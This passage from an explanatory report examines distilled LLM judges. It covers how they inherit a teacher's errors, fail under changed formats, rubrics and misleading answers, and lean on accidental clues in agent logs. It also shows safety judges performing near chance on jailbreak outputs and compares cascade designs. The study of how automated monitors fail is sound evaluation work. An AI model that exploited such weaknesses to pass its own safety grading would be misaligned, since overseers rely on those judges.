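| Second model's labels only | 26.9% | 36.0% |
| Both sets of labels mixed | 19.4% | 33.5% |
| Average of the two judges' weights | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| AGDe-Judge | 39.1% | 37.3% |

AGDe-Judge, the researchers' own method, drops training examples in which the two answers seem too close in quality, then has the second model look for serious flaws in both answers and revise GPT-4's explanation. The resulting judges beat the one trained only by GPT-4 on five of six ordinary benchmarks, but they still chose correctly less often than chance on the flawed GPT-4 answers. The 39.1% fell to 27.7% with a looser cutoff for dropping examples and to 23.9% with a stricter one. The main result uses the cutoff that did best on these same tests.

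Just replacing GPT-4 produced most of the improvement when Qwen2.5 was the second model. Choosing a large judge unrelated to the models under test is therefore a sensible first step, though accuracy drops somewhat if the replacement is a weaker judge.

Adding teachers helps only if their errors differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Training labels from a majority vote can therefore be worse than labels from one good judge. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to models whose errors overlapped and gained 3.5 points over a simple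 majority vote, but they used the votes to check answers, not to train a judge.

Human corrections can supply information that the models lack, but a few scattered corrections won't change the large judge's typical verdict. Correcting 500 labels would change only 0.7% of How2Judge's 73,000 training labels. People can do more by finding a type of item the large judge consistently gets wrong and revising the rubric before the judge labels the training set, because the revision affects every item of that type.

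Yamamoto and Wainwright instead use correct labels to train the teacher to predict the student's errors. They then use those predictions to correct the student, and repeat the process. In their theoretical analysis, the student can become as accurate as the data allow even with a biased teacher. They tested the method only on simulated data and image classification, so its value for judges is unknown.

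Developers can also adjust a judge's scores after training. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this on GPT-4, which favored models trained on its answers. They measured how much more often its errors helped those models than hurt them. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples cut the difference from 17.8 points to 7.3, while a prompt meant to reduce the bias left it at 18.3. The same method could work for a distilled judge, but developers would need examples that reveal its own bias.

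## Where does a distilled judge fail on material unlike its training data?

A distilled judge learns from the large judge's verdicts only on items its developers selected. Later it may have to grade answers from newer models, apply a revised rubric, or score single answers after training on pairs. Developers usually test it on items held back from the same collection, so the tests don't cover these changes.

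### The 2024 study of fine-tuned judges

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four fine-tuned judges on tasks they had not been trained for. Three of them, JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus, were the early distilled judges from 2023. The paper lists the fourth, Auto-J, as trained on human labels.

On its own test set, each judge came within seven points of GPT-4 or beat it. JudgeLM matched 82.4% of its test labels, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4. Prometheus's scores correlated at 0.86 with its test labels, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4's scores. But GPT-4 supplied both the training and test labels for these two judges, so the figures measure how closely they reproduce GPT-4's judgments and don't show that Prometheus grades better than GPT-4.

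Distilled judges did worst when the grading format changed. Prometheus was trained to score one answer at a time, and when asked to compare two, it gave the labeled verdict on only 24.6% of JudgeLM's test pairs. Scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54.2%. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained on pairs, and their scores for single answers had correlations of only about 0.4 with Prometheus's test labels. A new source of data in a familiar format was much less of a problem. JudgeLM scored 68.2% on PandaLM's test pairs, almost the same as PandaLM itself (69.0%).

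The researchers also used LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which only one answer follows the instructions. In four of its five parts, the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on the four misleading sets |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 62.0% | 23.1–46.8% |
| PandaLM 7B | 59.0% | 16.5–42.6% |
| Auto-J 13B | 70.0% | 20.9–46.8% |
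| Prometheus 7B | 53.0% | 17.4–32.6% |
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 64.2–76.6% |

Every fine-tuned judge scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on all four misleading sets. On one of them, JudgeLM scored 23.1% and GPT-4 scored 64.2%.

Changing the grading criteria had little effect on the judges' verdicts. Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J and Prometheus to grade only one quality, such as factual accuracy or toxicity, then repeated the test with each judge's original, general prompt. On answers that might contain invented facts, Prometheus was right 47.9% of the time with the specific prompt and 48.9% with the general one, while GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time. The one clear exception was when Auto-J compared answers for safety. The specific prompt raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it had not lost all ability to follow a new criterion.

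JudgeLM and PandaLM also did not follow a prompt to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, and kept to the output format they had learned. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. This drop is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the examples also cut GPT-4's accuracy, from 75.8% to 64.9%.

### Had the judges become classifiers?

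Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turned each judge into a classifier for one task. To test this, they trained three models on the same labels: Vicuna 7B, which writes its verdict as text; the same model with a new output layer that only picks a label; and DeBERTa, a classifier about one-twentieth the size of Vicuna.

On JudgeLM's test set, the three trained models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. When one model's verdicts were treated as correct and another's were scored against them, F1 was 83 to 85 between any two of the trained models but only 64 to 65 between each of them and GPT-4. On Prometheus's test set, the trained models' scores had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with one another and about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

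This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because students lose much of their teacher's random variation, and two trained on the same labels should therefore agree with each other more than with the teacher. The small classifier's accuracy is more informative. If DeBERTa does nearly as well as a model 20 times its size, a judge can score high on the test with little of the larger model's ability, so a high score can't show whether the judge has kept the general abilities it would need for a different task. The researchers' own remedy was a cascade with GPT-4 as the large judge.

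A distilled judge can also learn the format of a verdict without learning how to decide it. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on more than 40,000 of a commercial judge's verdicts on school test questions. The student's recall on failures rose from 8% to 63%, but its F1 never went above 0.25. At 63% recall, this means the commercial judge had failed at most about 16% of the questions the student marked as failures. An ordinary held-out test is enough to catch this problem, whereas the judges in Huang and colleagues' study had passed their ordinary tests.

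### Do newer judges have the same problem?

The four judges in the 2024 study started from models released in 2023 or earlier, and small models have improved a lot since then. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 judges that had not been fine-tuned for judging. On average across eight benchmarks, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, agreed with the reference verdicts 89.6% of the time, and Qwen3-4B agreed 87.8% of the time. A small judge can therefore work on several kinds of material.

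Training a model specifically as a judge doesn't guarantee that it will judge well across a broad range of tasks. *JudgePanel* (2026) compared general models with trained judges on four benchmarks, and the trained judges did not consistently do better. Even two with 70 billion parameters did not perform well across all four.

These results suggest a quick check before using a distilled judge on new material. Developers can run the judge and its base model on the same items with the same prompt. If the base model is more accurate, training has made the judge worse on that material, and they could use the base model instead.

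### Newer answers and unfamiliar questions

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how well a judge performs as the models it grades improve. They used olympiad-style mathematics problems from DeepScaleR and multi-subject multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Each test item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems and the newer ones 42% to 50%.

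Researchers trained three judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters on verdicts and explanations from GPT-4o. They knew the correct answers, so they could separate GPT-4o's right verdicts from its wrong ones. They used three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning used only the right verdicts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the judge to prefer right verdicts over wrong ones. The third method combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO.

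The table shows percentage-point changes in accuracy on the mathematics problems. A judge had to pick the correct answer in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Change | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on older answers grades newer ones | −0.9 to −4.2 | −1.6 to −5.5 | −3.2 to −6.2 |
| Training on newer answers instead, then grading newer ones | +0.3 to +2.0 | +4.3 to +7.0 | +4.0 to +7.6 |
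| Judge grades unfamiliar questions instead of familiar ones | +0.6 to −4.7 | −2.8 to −9.4 | −4.7 to −10.2 |

All the judges did worse on newer answers, but fine-tuning may not be the cause. Without fine-tuning, the same three models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so the newer pairs were probably harder to judge. On MMLU-Pro, the fine-tuned judges lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points, and the models without fine-tuning lost 1.3 to 1.4.

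The gains from training on newer answers are better evidence that training data goes out of date, because the judges were tested on the same items. Even so, training on older answers still produced most of the improvement. On newer answers, the 24-billion-parameter model scored 38.0% before fine-tuning, 65.2% after combined training on older answers and 71.1% after the same training on newer ones.

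A judge trained on newer answers could also grade older ones with little loss of accuracy. Its accuracy on them was between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of a judge trained on older answers.

Singh and colleagues used DPO to give old judges further training on newer answers, but this was less effective than training afresh. In the version they highlight, accuracy on newer answers to unfamiliar questions rose by 3.3 points for one judge and 0.7 for another, and did not improve for the third. Training afresh on newer answers raised it by 4.3 to 7.0 points. They nonetheless describe the DPO result as a good balance between old and new.

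The fine-tuned judges lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar questions. The "familiar" test paired questions from the training set with new answers, so the judges had seen the questions but not the answers. The untrained models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions differed by less than two points, which rules out a large difference in difficulty. The fine-tuned judges had probably learned something about the particular questions, such as their correct answers.

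Supervised fine-tuning, the method behind How2Judge and LinkedIn's judge, generally had the smallest losses, but these judges also learned less with it. When trained on newer answers, the 24-billion-parameter model reached 47.7% with supervised fine-tuning and 71.1% with the combined method, so the smaller losses are no reason to prefer supervised fine-tuning.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports an even wider gap for a model distilled to advise a coding agent on engineering choices. Accuracy rose from 48.6% to 92.9% on questions from training, but only from 42.7% to 62.4% on questions from new tasks. Some of what the student learned carried over, but far less than its score on the training questions suggested.

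### A clue that disappears

Splitting the data by task prevents a judge from benefiting from familiar questions. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that the split doesn't help if every task contains the same accidental clue to the right verdict.

Some judges read the log of an AI agent's work and identify the step where it went wrong. One benchmark creates these logs by planting an error in a run. In 310 of the 311 logs from an agent called ALFAgent, the agent's written reasoning happened to stop right after the planted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, ignoring what the text says, is therefore right on 99.7% of these logs.

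The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on the benchmark's labels, training each size twice. The judges were 99.7% to 100% accurate on tasks kept out of training. GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, scored 58.8%.

They then filled in the missing reasoning after each error with plausible text about the task. Each error stayed in place, so the right answer did not change. The two smaller judges lost 98 and 99 percentage points, and the two larger ones lost 31 and 36. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. The 8-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5 points when tested before fine-tuning, so the added text alone can't explain the large drops.

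The fine-tuned judges depended on the clue, and their answers were unreliable without it. They had not simply learned to pick the last step with reasoning, since at most 8.4% of the answers that had been at the old stopping point moved to the new one after the change. Most of the wrong answers were after the error.

These judges learned from the benchmark's labels, not from another judge's verdicts, and all the errors were planted using the same method. A distilled judge could still learn the same clue. GPT-4.1 chose the step where the reasoning stopped in nearly 60% of the logs because the error was usually there. A student trained on its verdicts might choose that step every time, though nobody appears to have tested this.

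Planted errors can differ from natural ones in other ways too. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that reads one turn of a log at a time. It located 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. The two kinds of error came from different mixes of tasks, which explains part of the gap. The result is still a reason for caution about artificial bad examples, such as those Zhang and colleagues made by attaching unrelated steps to real searches.

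### A revised rubric

A company may change its grading policy after training a judge. Whether the judge can follow the new policy depends on whether it applies the rubric in its prompt or mostly repeats the decisions it learned.

Small models can ignore a rubric even when they haven't been fine-tuned as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for medical answers and gave them to Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model. Its verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Still, the result makes it harder to blame fine-tuning alone for the ignored criteria in the 2024 study.

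Training on many rubrics might help. In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter judge to label answers as safe or unsafe. They had about 28,000 examples with fixed rubrics and another 27,000 with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each case. They tested the judge on 520 human-labeled answers about finance under three differently worded rubrics.

| Training | Lowest and highest accuracy | Difference |
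|---|---|---|
| None (Gemma 3 12B) | 85.2–91.4% | 6.2 points |
| Fixed rubrics only | 91.7–93.2% | 1.4 points |
| Fixed and varied rubrics mixed from the start | 89.2–92.8% | 3.6 points |
| Fixed rubrics first, varied ones added gradually | 94.1–94.9% | 0.8 points |

Simply mixing in the varied rubrics made the judge less accurate and less consistent, which Lim and colleagues attribute to noise in the rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote. Adding them gradually gave the best result, but a 0.8-point difference is only four answers out of 520, and most of the figures come from a single training run.

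A larger problem is that the correct verdicts were the same under all three rubrics, so a judge that ignored the rubric and repeated the verdicts it had learned would show no difference between them. The test therefore shows that the judge tolerates new wording, but not that it can apply a new rule.

To test that, developers need items whose correct verdict changes with the rubric. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image filters this way. It shows a model the same image under two policies that require different decisions and keeps some policies out of training. Developers of a text judge could do the same by reversing or removing a rule and regrading the affected answers.

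Training on one policy can leave a judge unable to follow another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) fine-tuned an image filter on a policy that allowed every image. The filter labeled every image safe and scored 0% under the other four policies. This case is extreme because every training label was "safe", but training on the policy at the other extreme also caused large drops. Reinforcement learning on the same data transferred better to other policies.

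Including the policy text in training doesn't solve the problem by itself. *UniGuard* (2026) added safety policies to the training of a 0.6-billion-parameter filter. The filter's score rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on the benchmark that supplied the policies but barely changed on two others.

### Safety judges

Researchers use safety judges to count how often a model gives a harmful answer. As people find new ways around a model's safeguards, the model's answers change, so these judges regularly have to grade answers unlike their training data.

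*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four trained safety judges with 6,642 human labels. The labelled answers came from four models subjected to several jailbreak methods. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, many of the judges' results were close to chance. Accuracy varied with the model being tested, the jailbreak method and the subject of the request. On some kinds of request, the judges nearly all agreed with one another but were wrong.

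These answers were harder to judge than usual. To save labeling effort, the researchers kept only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would probably have marked correctly. The near-chance results therefore apply to the flagged answers, and the same judges would score higher on a full set of responses.

In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected human labels for 11,100 answers, a sample not limited to those another judge had flagged. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.76 with the human labels, while three specialized safety judges had kappas of 0.35, 0.05 and about 0. One reason may be that each specialized judge had learned its own definition of "unsafe", while GPT-4o received the study's rubric in its prompt. The specialized judges might do better at the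 task their developers intended.

Small changes in an answer's style can also mislead a judge. Lim and colleagues cite work by Eiras and colleagues in which such changes raised a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by as much as 24 percentage points. A safety judge can therefore rate one model safer than another when the two differ mainly in tone.

### What a held-out sample can't reveal

If developers set aside a random tenth of their data for testing, the test items share the source models, rubric, format and accidental clues of the training items. Testing on them can reveal whether a judge has memorized individual training items or failed to learn the task, but not how it will perform when any of those shared features changes.

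A larger test sample from the same source doesn't do much to reveal that a judge relies on a clue. Suppose a clue points to the right verdict on 97% of items, and a judge relies on it entirely. The judge will score about 97% whether the sample has 200 items or 20,000. The larger sample contains about 600 exceptions instead of six, but they are useful only if developers know about the clue and score those items separately. Developers couldn't do that with the ALFAgent logs, because the clue failed in only one of the 311.

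Each kind of change needs its own test:

| What changes | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The questions | Keep all answers to a question, or all items from a task, on the same side of the split |
| The models that write the answers | Leave the newest models out of training and test on their answers |
| A clue unrelated to quality | Move or remove the clue without changing the correct verdict |
| The rubric | Change a rule so that some correct verdicts reverse |
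| The grading format | Test single scores and comparisons separately |
| The style of the answers | Include polished wrong answers and plain correct ones |

How2Judge's training data came from 14 models, so the researchers could easily test how it handles new models. They could train another copy without answers from the strongest few and measure how much less accurate it is on those answers than the original. The published test does not isolate the effect of judging new models.

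When the distilled judge fails one of these tests, the usual remedy is to retrain it on new labels. Once OpenAI shuts down o3, LinkedIn may have to get those labels from a different large judge. That judge could disagree with o3 even about parts of the search policy that haven't changed, so the team would have to check it against the human reference before using its labels.

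## When should the distilled judge pass a case to the large judge?

Retraining a distilled judge takes time and new labels. Until it is retrained, developers can keep using it in a cascade, where the large judge grades the items on which the distilled judge has low confidence. The cascade is as accurate as the large judge alone only if the distilled judge matches the large judge's accuracy on the remaining items.

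### How a cascade works

The distilled judge gives each verdict a confidence score, such as the probability it assigned to that verdict. If the score reaches a threshold developers set in advance, the system keeps the verdict. Otherwise, it passes the case to the large judge, whose verdict replaces the distilled judge's.

The large judge normally grades a deferred item without seeing the distilled judge's verdict. Seeing the verdict would give the large judge more information, but might also lead it to repeat a mistake.

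The share of items deferred determines the cost. LinkedIn's large judge costs 92 times as much as its smaller one, so deferring 40% of items would cost about 41% as much as sending every item to the large judge, and deferring 99% would save nothing. These figures assume that running the large judge on a deferred item costs no more than running it on an average one, which may be wrong if harder items need more reasoning.

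A weak distilled judge can push a cascade close to that break-even point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast models that return decisions without writing text, warns that a cascade will defer 90% to 100% of items if its first model performs near chance. This happens even when that model's confidence scores are accurate, because accurate scores will be low for almost every item.

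### When a cascade beats the large judge

On deferred items, a cascade gives the large judge's own verdicts, so it can't be better or worse than the large judge there. Any difference in accuracy comes from the items the distilled judge keeps. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, express this as an identity:

accuracy of cascade − accuracy of large judge = share of items kept × (cheap judge's accuracy on kept items − large judge's accuracy on kept items)

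Suppose a distilled judge keeps 600 of 1,000 items:

| Kept items | Number |
|---|---|
| Both judges right | 540 |
| Only the distilled judge right | 20 |
| Only the large judge right | 15 |
| Both judges wrong | 25 |

The cascade gets 20 items right that the large judge would get wrong, and gets 15 wrong that the large judge would get right. It is therefore right on five more of the 1,000 items, a gain of 0.5 percentage points, with only 40% of the large-judge calls. The identity gives the same result. The distilled judge is right on 93.3% of the kept items and the large judge on 92.5%, and multiplying that difference by the 60% of items kept gives 0.5 points.

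The large judge may correct dozens of the distilled judge's errors among the 400 deferred items. Those corrections are why a cascade beats the distilled judge alone, but they don't add to the cascade's lead over the large judge alone.

The saving in this example is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. If the two judges were equally good on the kept items, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 about half the time.

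A distilled judge can correct few of its large judge's errors, because it learned to give the same verdicts. On the 200 human-labeled how-to instructions, How2Judge alone was right on 7, GPT-5 alone was right on 12, and both were wrong on 27. With a perfect confidence score, a cascade would keep How2Judge's verdict on the 7 and pass the 12 to GPT-5, reaching 86.5% accuracy compared with GPT-5's 83.0%. No threshold could do better, because both judges are wrong on the other 27. With a useless confidence score that kept a random 60% of items, the cascade would average 81.5%. Chang and colleagues didn't test a cascade, so we don't know where in that range a real one would fall.

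### Deferring the less confident half

Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuned judges did badly outside their training tasks, and they proposed a cascade called CascadedEval as a remedy. They tested it with JudgeLM as the distilled judge and GPT-4 as the large judge that grades deferred items. JudgeLM learned from GPT-4's verdicts, so this is a rare test of a distilled judge paired with a version of its teacher.

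The confidence score uses entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over every token the model might write next. If a judge gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 0.69. CascadedEval averages the entropy over all the tokens in the judge's output, then subtracts the base model's entropy for the same output to isolate the confidence that came from fine-tuning. It sends the half of the items with the lowest confidence to GPT-4.

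| Test set | JudgeLM alone | Cascade | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench (safety) | 82.8% | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| JudgeLM's test | 82.4% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM's test | 68.2% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J's test | 45.3% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| Average | 69.7% | 77.5% | 78.9% |

The cascade came within 1.4 points of GPT-4 on average while calling it on only half the items. But much of the cascade's 7.8-point gain over the distilled judge alone came from using GPT-4 more. Sending GPT-4 a random half of the items would have produced an average of about 74.3%, so choosing them by confidence score added about 3.2 points. The cascade beat GPT-4 only on JudgeLM's own test, where GPT-4 had supplied the labels.

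Subtracting the base model's entropy seems to add little. With plain entropy as the confidence measure, JudgeLM's average score was 65.4 on the half of the items it was more confident about. The average was 65.3 with the adjusted version and 59.4 on a random half. Plain entropy also takes less compute, because the adjustment requires running the base model on every item.

The fixed 50% share is a bigger weakness. The cascade deferred half the items on both tests, even though JudgeLM was only two points behind GPT-4 on its own test and 16 points behind on SALAD-Bench. Developers need some labeled examples of the material to adapt the share to it.

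### Guaranteeing a rate of agreement with people

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use human labels to set the confidence threshold, and let users choose how often the verdicts should agree with people. Their cascade can contain several judges. If none is confident enough about an item, it gets no verdict. The guarantee of agreement covers only items that get a verdict.

The method needs a good confidence score, and Jung and colleagues found that the usual ones were too high. When GPT-4 compared chatbot answers from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the probability it assigned to its verdicts differed from its accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. Their alternative, called simulated annotators, prompts the judge five times. Each prompt contains five example comparisons labeled by one person, and the judge predicts that person's choice on the new item. The system averages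 the five sets of probabilities, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

This cut the average gap from 22 points to 9.5 for GPT-4, and from 37 to 7.5 for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. The name may overstate what the method does, because GPT-4's gap still fell to 11 points when Jung and colleagues replaced the human labels with random ones. Most of GPT-4's improvement on this test therefore didn't depend on the examples reflecting real preferences.

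To choose the threshold, developers run the judge on a calibration set of human-labeled items, typically about 500. They begin with a very strict threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with the human labels on the items it keeps. They use that count to calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest disagreement rate that is reasonably consistent with the data. If the bound is within the chosen limit, they lower the threshold slightly and repeat. They stop when the bound first exceeds the limit and use the last threshold that passed.

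Suppose the limit is 10% disagreement and developers accept a 10% risk of exceeding it:

| Threshold | Items kept | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 15 | 7.5% | 10.5% | Fail |

The developers would use a threshold of 0.95 because the true rate at 0.90 could plausibly be above 10%, even though the observed rate is below it. Developers can test many thresholds without the usual correction for multiple tests if they test them in a fixed order and stop at the first failure.

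In a cascade, developers repeat this procedure for each judge, using only the calibration items that earlier judges deferred. With three judges, each gets a third of the 10% risk, so the chance that any of them exceeds the limit is at most 10%. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it can't be higher than the highest of them.

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 random data splits. On comparisons of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs and graded 55.7% of items. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold based on the observed agreement rate, graded 57.7% of items but met the target in only 47.5% of runs. On chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it graded every item. The cascade met a target of 85% in 91% of runs by leaving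 more than a third of the items ungraded.

Simulated annotators can cancel out the saving, because each one requires another call to the judge. With five per judge, the chatbot cascade cost 2.8 times as much in OpenAI fees as calling GPT-4 once per item. With one, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and covered 60.9% of items, compared with 63.2% with five.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration items are a random sample of the kind of material the cascade will grade. Jung and colleagues relaxed this assumption slightly by calibrating on answers from one group of models and testing on answers from another. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though at the 85% target it covered only 55.4% of items. This is encouraging for teams that grade new models, but the test didn't change the task type or rubric. The guarantee is also an average over all graded items, so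 agreement could be much lower on a difficult subset.

The method works with any judge that gives a confidence score, including a distilled one. The labels may be the main obstacle, since 500 calibration items would cost $9,000 at the $18 an item that Chang and colleagues paid for three annotators.

### Setting a threshold with about 100 labels

A team can need fewer labels if it only wants the cascade to be nearly as accurate as the large judge. Li and colleagues, who paired JEV with GPT-6, ran both judges on a small labeled set. At each possible threshold, they scored an item +1 if only the cascade was right, −1 if only GPT-6 was right, and 0 otherwise. They chose the lowest threshold at which the cascade trailed GPT-6 by no more than two points.

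Choosing the threshold by average score alone is risky. In simulations, this rule chose a threshold that lost more than two points on other items in 40% to 50% of cases, and more labels didn't help. Requiring the lower confidence bound of the average to stay above −2 points cut that risk to about 5% with roughly 100 labels. Setting a separate threshold for each of the two benchmarks in the simulation cut it below 1%.

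Mixing easy and hard material is risky, as one of their tests shows. They chose a threshold for a cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6 Sol using 64 pairs from RewardBench, which contains mostly ordinary comparisons, and 32 from the harder JudgeBench. On new items, the cascade scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench, a loss that the overall average would have mostly hidden.

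Li and colleagues then tested the cascade live on 570 pairs from two difficult sets, using the stricter rule and separate thresholds. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of the pairs and GPT-6 alone on 90.2%. The cascade also scored 90.2%, but it deferred 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of GPT-6's fee. A verdict took about 0.16 seconds when JEV decided the pair itself and 2.2 seconds when it deferred.

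Cascades fail when the distilled judge is confidently wrong. In another test, 7.9% of the verdicts JEV gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. When JEV had to spot false statements in long answers without a reference, it was right only 53.5% of the time, yet its average confidence was 0.91. Its confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could have helped.

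This is a particular concern for distilled judges. JudgeLM and PandaLM chose the wrong answer more often than the right one on LLMBar's misleading pairs. If they were also confident in those wrong verdicts, a cascade would keep the verdicts instead of passing the cases to the large judge. The four tests of CascadedEval didn't include LLMBar.

### Calling a third judge when two disagree

Disagreement between judges can replace the confidence score. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) presents a method of this kind, later renamed CLEV. Two judges grade every item, a third grades only the items on which the first two disagree, and the majority verdict is final.

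In a test on short answers to factual questions, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B graded every answer, and GPT-3.5 decided the cases where they disagreed. All three judges were given a reference answer. The combined system's kappa with the human majority was higher than any single judge's for all 16 combinations of dataset and answering model. On one set of answers written by Mixtral, kappa was 0.95 for the system and 0.78 to 0.90 for the individual judges.

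For true-or-false verdicts, calling the third judge only when the first two disagree gives the same results as having all three vote on every item, because two matching votes are already a majority. If the first two disagree on 10% of items, the third has to grade only that 10%.

Two distilled judges that learned from different large judges could grade each item first, with a third large model breaking ties. This seems more promising than starting with a distilled judge and its own large judge. The large judge would then have to grade every item, which removes most of the saving, and the two would agree on many wrong verdicts. With How2Judge and GPT-5 as the starting pair, even a third judge that was always right would raise accuracy only to 86.5%, the same limit as for a cascade with a perfect confidence score.

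### When the large judge repeats the mistake

Rao and Callison-Burch tested how often a fallback judge corrects a cheap judge's confident errors. The cheap judges were JEV and Perplexity's Decider, an open 27-billion-parameter model. Both are classifiers and write no text. The fallbacks were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are from their companies' faster, cheaper tier and write explanations with their verdicts.

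Every judge graded the same 5,003 pairs, each made up of a text and one criterion. The pairs came from seven benchmarks with human labels and were grouped into nine panels. The texts included chemistry answers, health advice, essays by language learners and chatbot conversations. Two panels used yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven mostly used graded scales.

The cheap judges did well as replacements for the flash-tier judges. JEV graded everything for six cents, and the flash-tier judges cost 29 to 325 times as much. In 27 comparisons, one for each flash-tier judge on each panel, JEV was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. For the Decider, those counts were eight and five.

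To study confident errors, Rao and Callison-Burch took JEV's 12 most confident wrong verdicts on each of the seven graded panels. Three flash-tier judges graded those 84 pairs, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. If the judges' errors had been independent, the expected share would have been 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that answer to other pairs with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider, the share was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%.

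Some of these errors may be defensible verdicts, since raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 pairs that several people had rated. But the pattern also appeared where people agreed. On the health panel, doctors had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors sampled, and the flash-tier judges repeated JEV's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10 or so.

JEV's confidence was still useful. On six of the seven graded panels, a correct verdict had a higher confidence score than a wrong one 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the excess of repeated errors was greatest among its most confident verdicts, which a cascade keeps.

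Rao and Callison-Burch replayed the recorded verdicts as cascades. The table shows the best JEV cascade on six of the panels, with the threshold that worked best on those same items:

| Panel | Pairs kept | Only JEV right | Only the fallback right | Lead over the fallback | Lead over the best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 720 of 819 | 63 | 26 | 4.5 points | −0.4 points |
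| Health advice | 270 of 406 | 18 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Conversations with a persona | 214 of 299 | 10 | 6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Assistant replies | 193 of 352 | 14 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Long explanations | 171 of 358 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Learners' essays | 2 of 1,548 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle columns give the counts that determine whether a cascade beats its fallback. On the pairs it kept, JEV was rarely right where the fallback was wrong, except on chemistry answers. There it beat the fallback by a wide margin, but asking JEV the question slightly differently and using no fallback worked even better. On learners' essays, JEV matched the human score only 13% of the time and its confidence didn't distinguish right scores from wrong ones, so the best cascade passed almost every essay to the fallback.

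Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the test with flash-tier judges that read the whole rubric at once and with judges that reasoned for longer. No JEV cascade with a flash-tier fallback beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, and no Decider cascade did by more than 1.7. These figures are optimistic because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the test items. When they chose each threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other, JEV cascades did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels in the main test.

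More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8% of JEV's most confident errors, and no cascade that used them beat the best judge from either price tier by more than 1.7 points.

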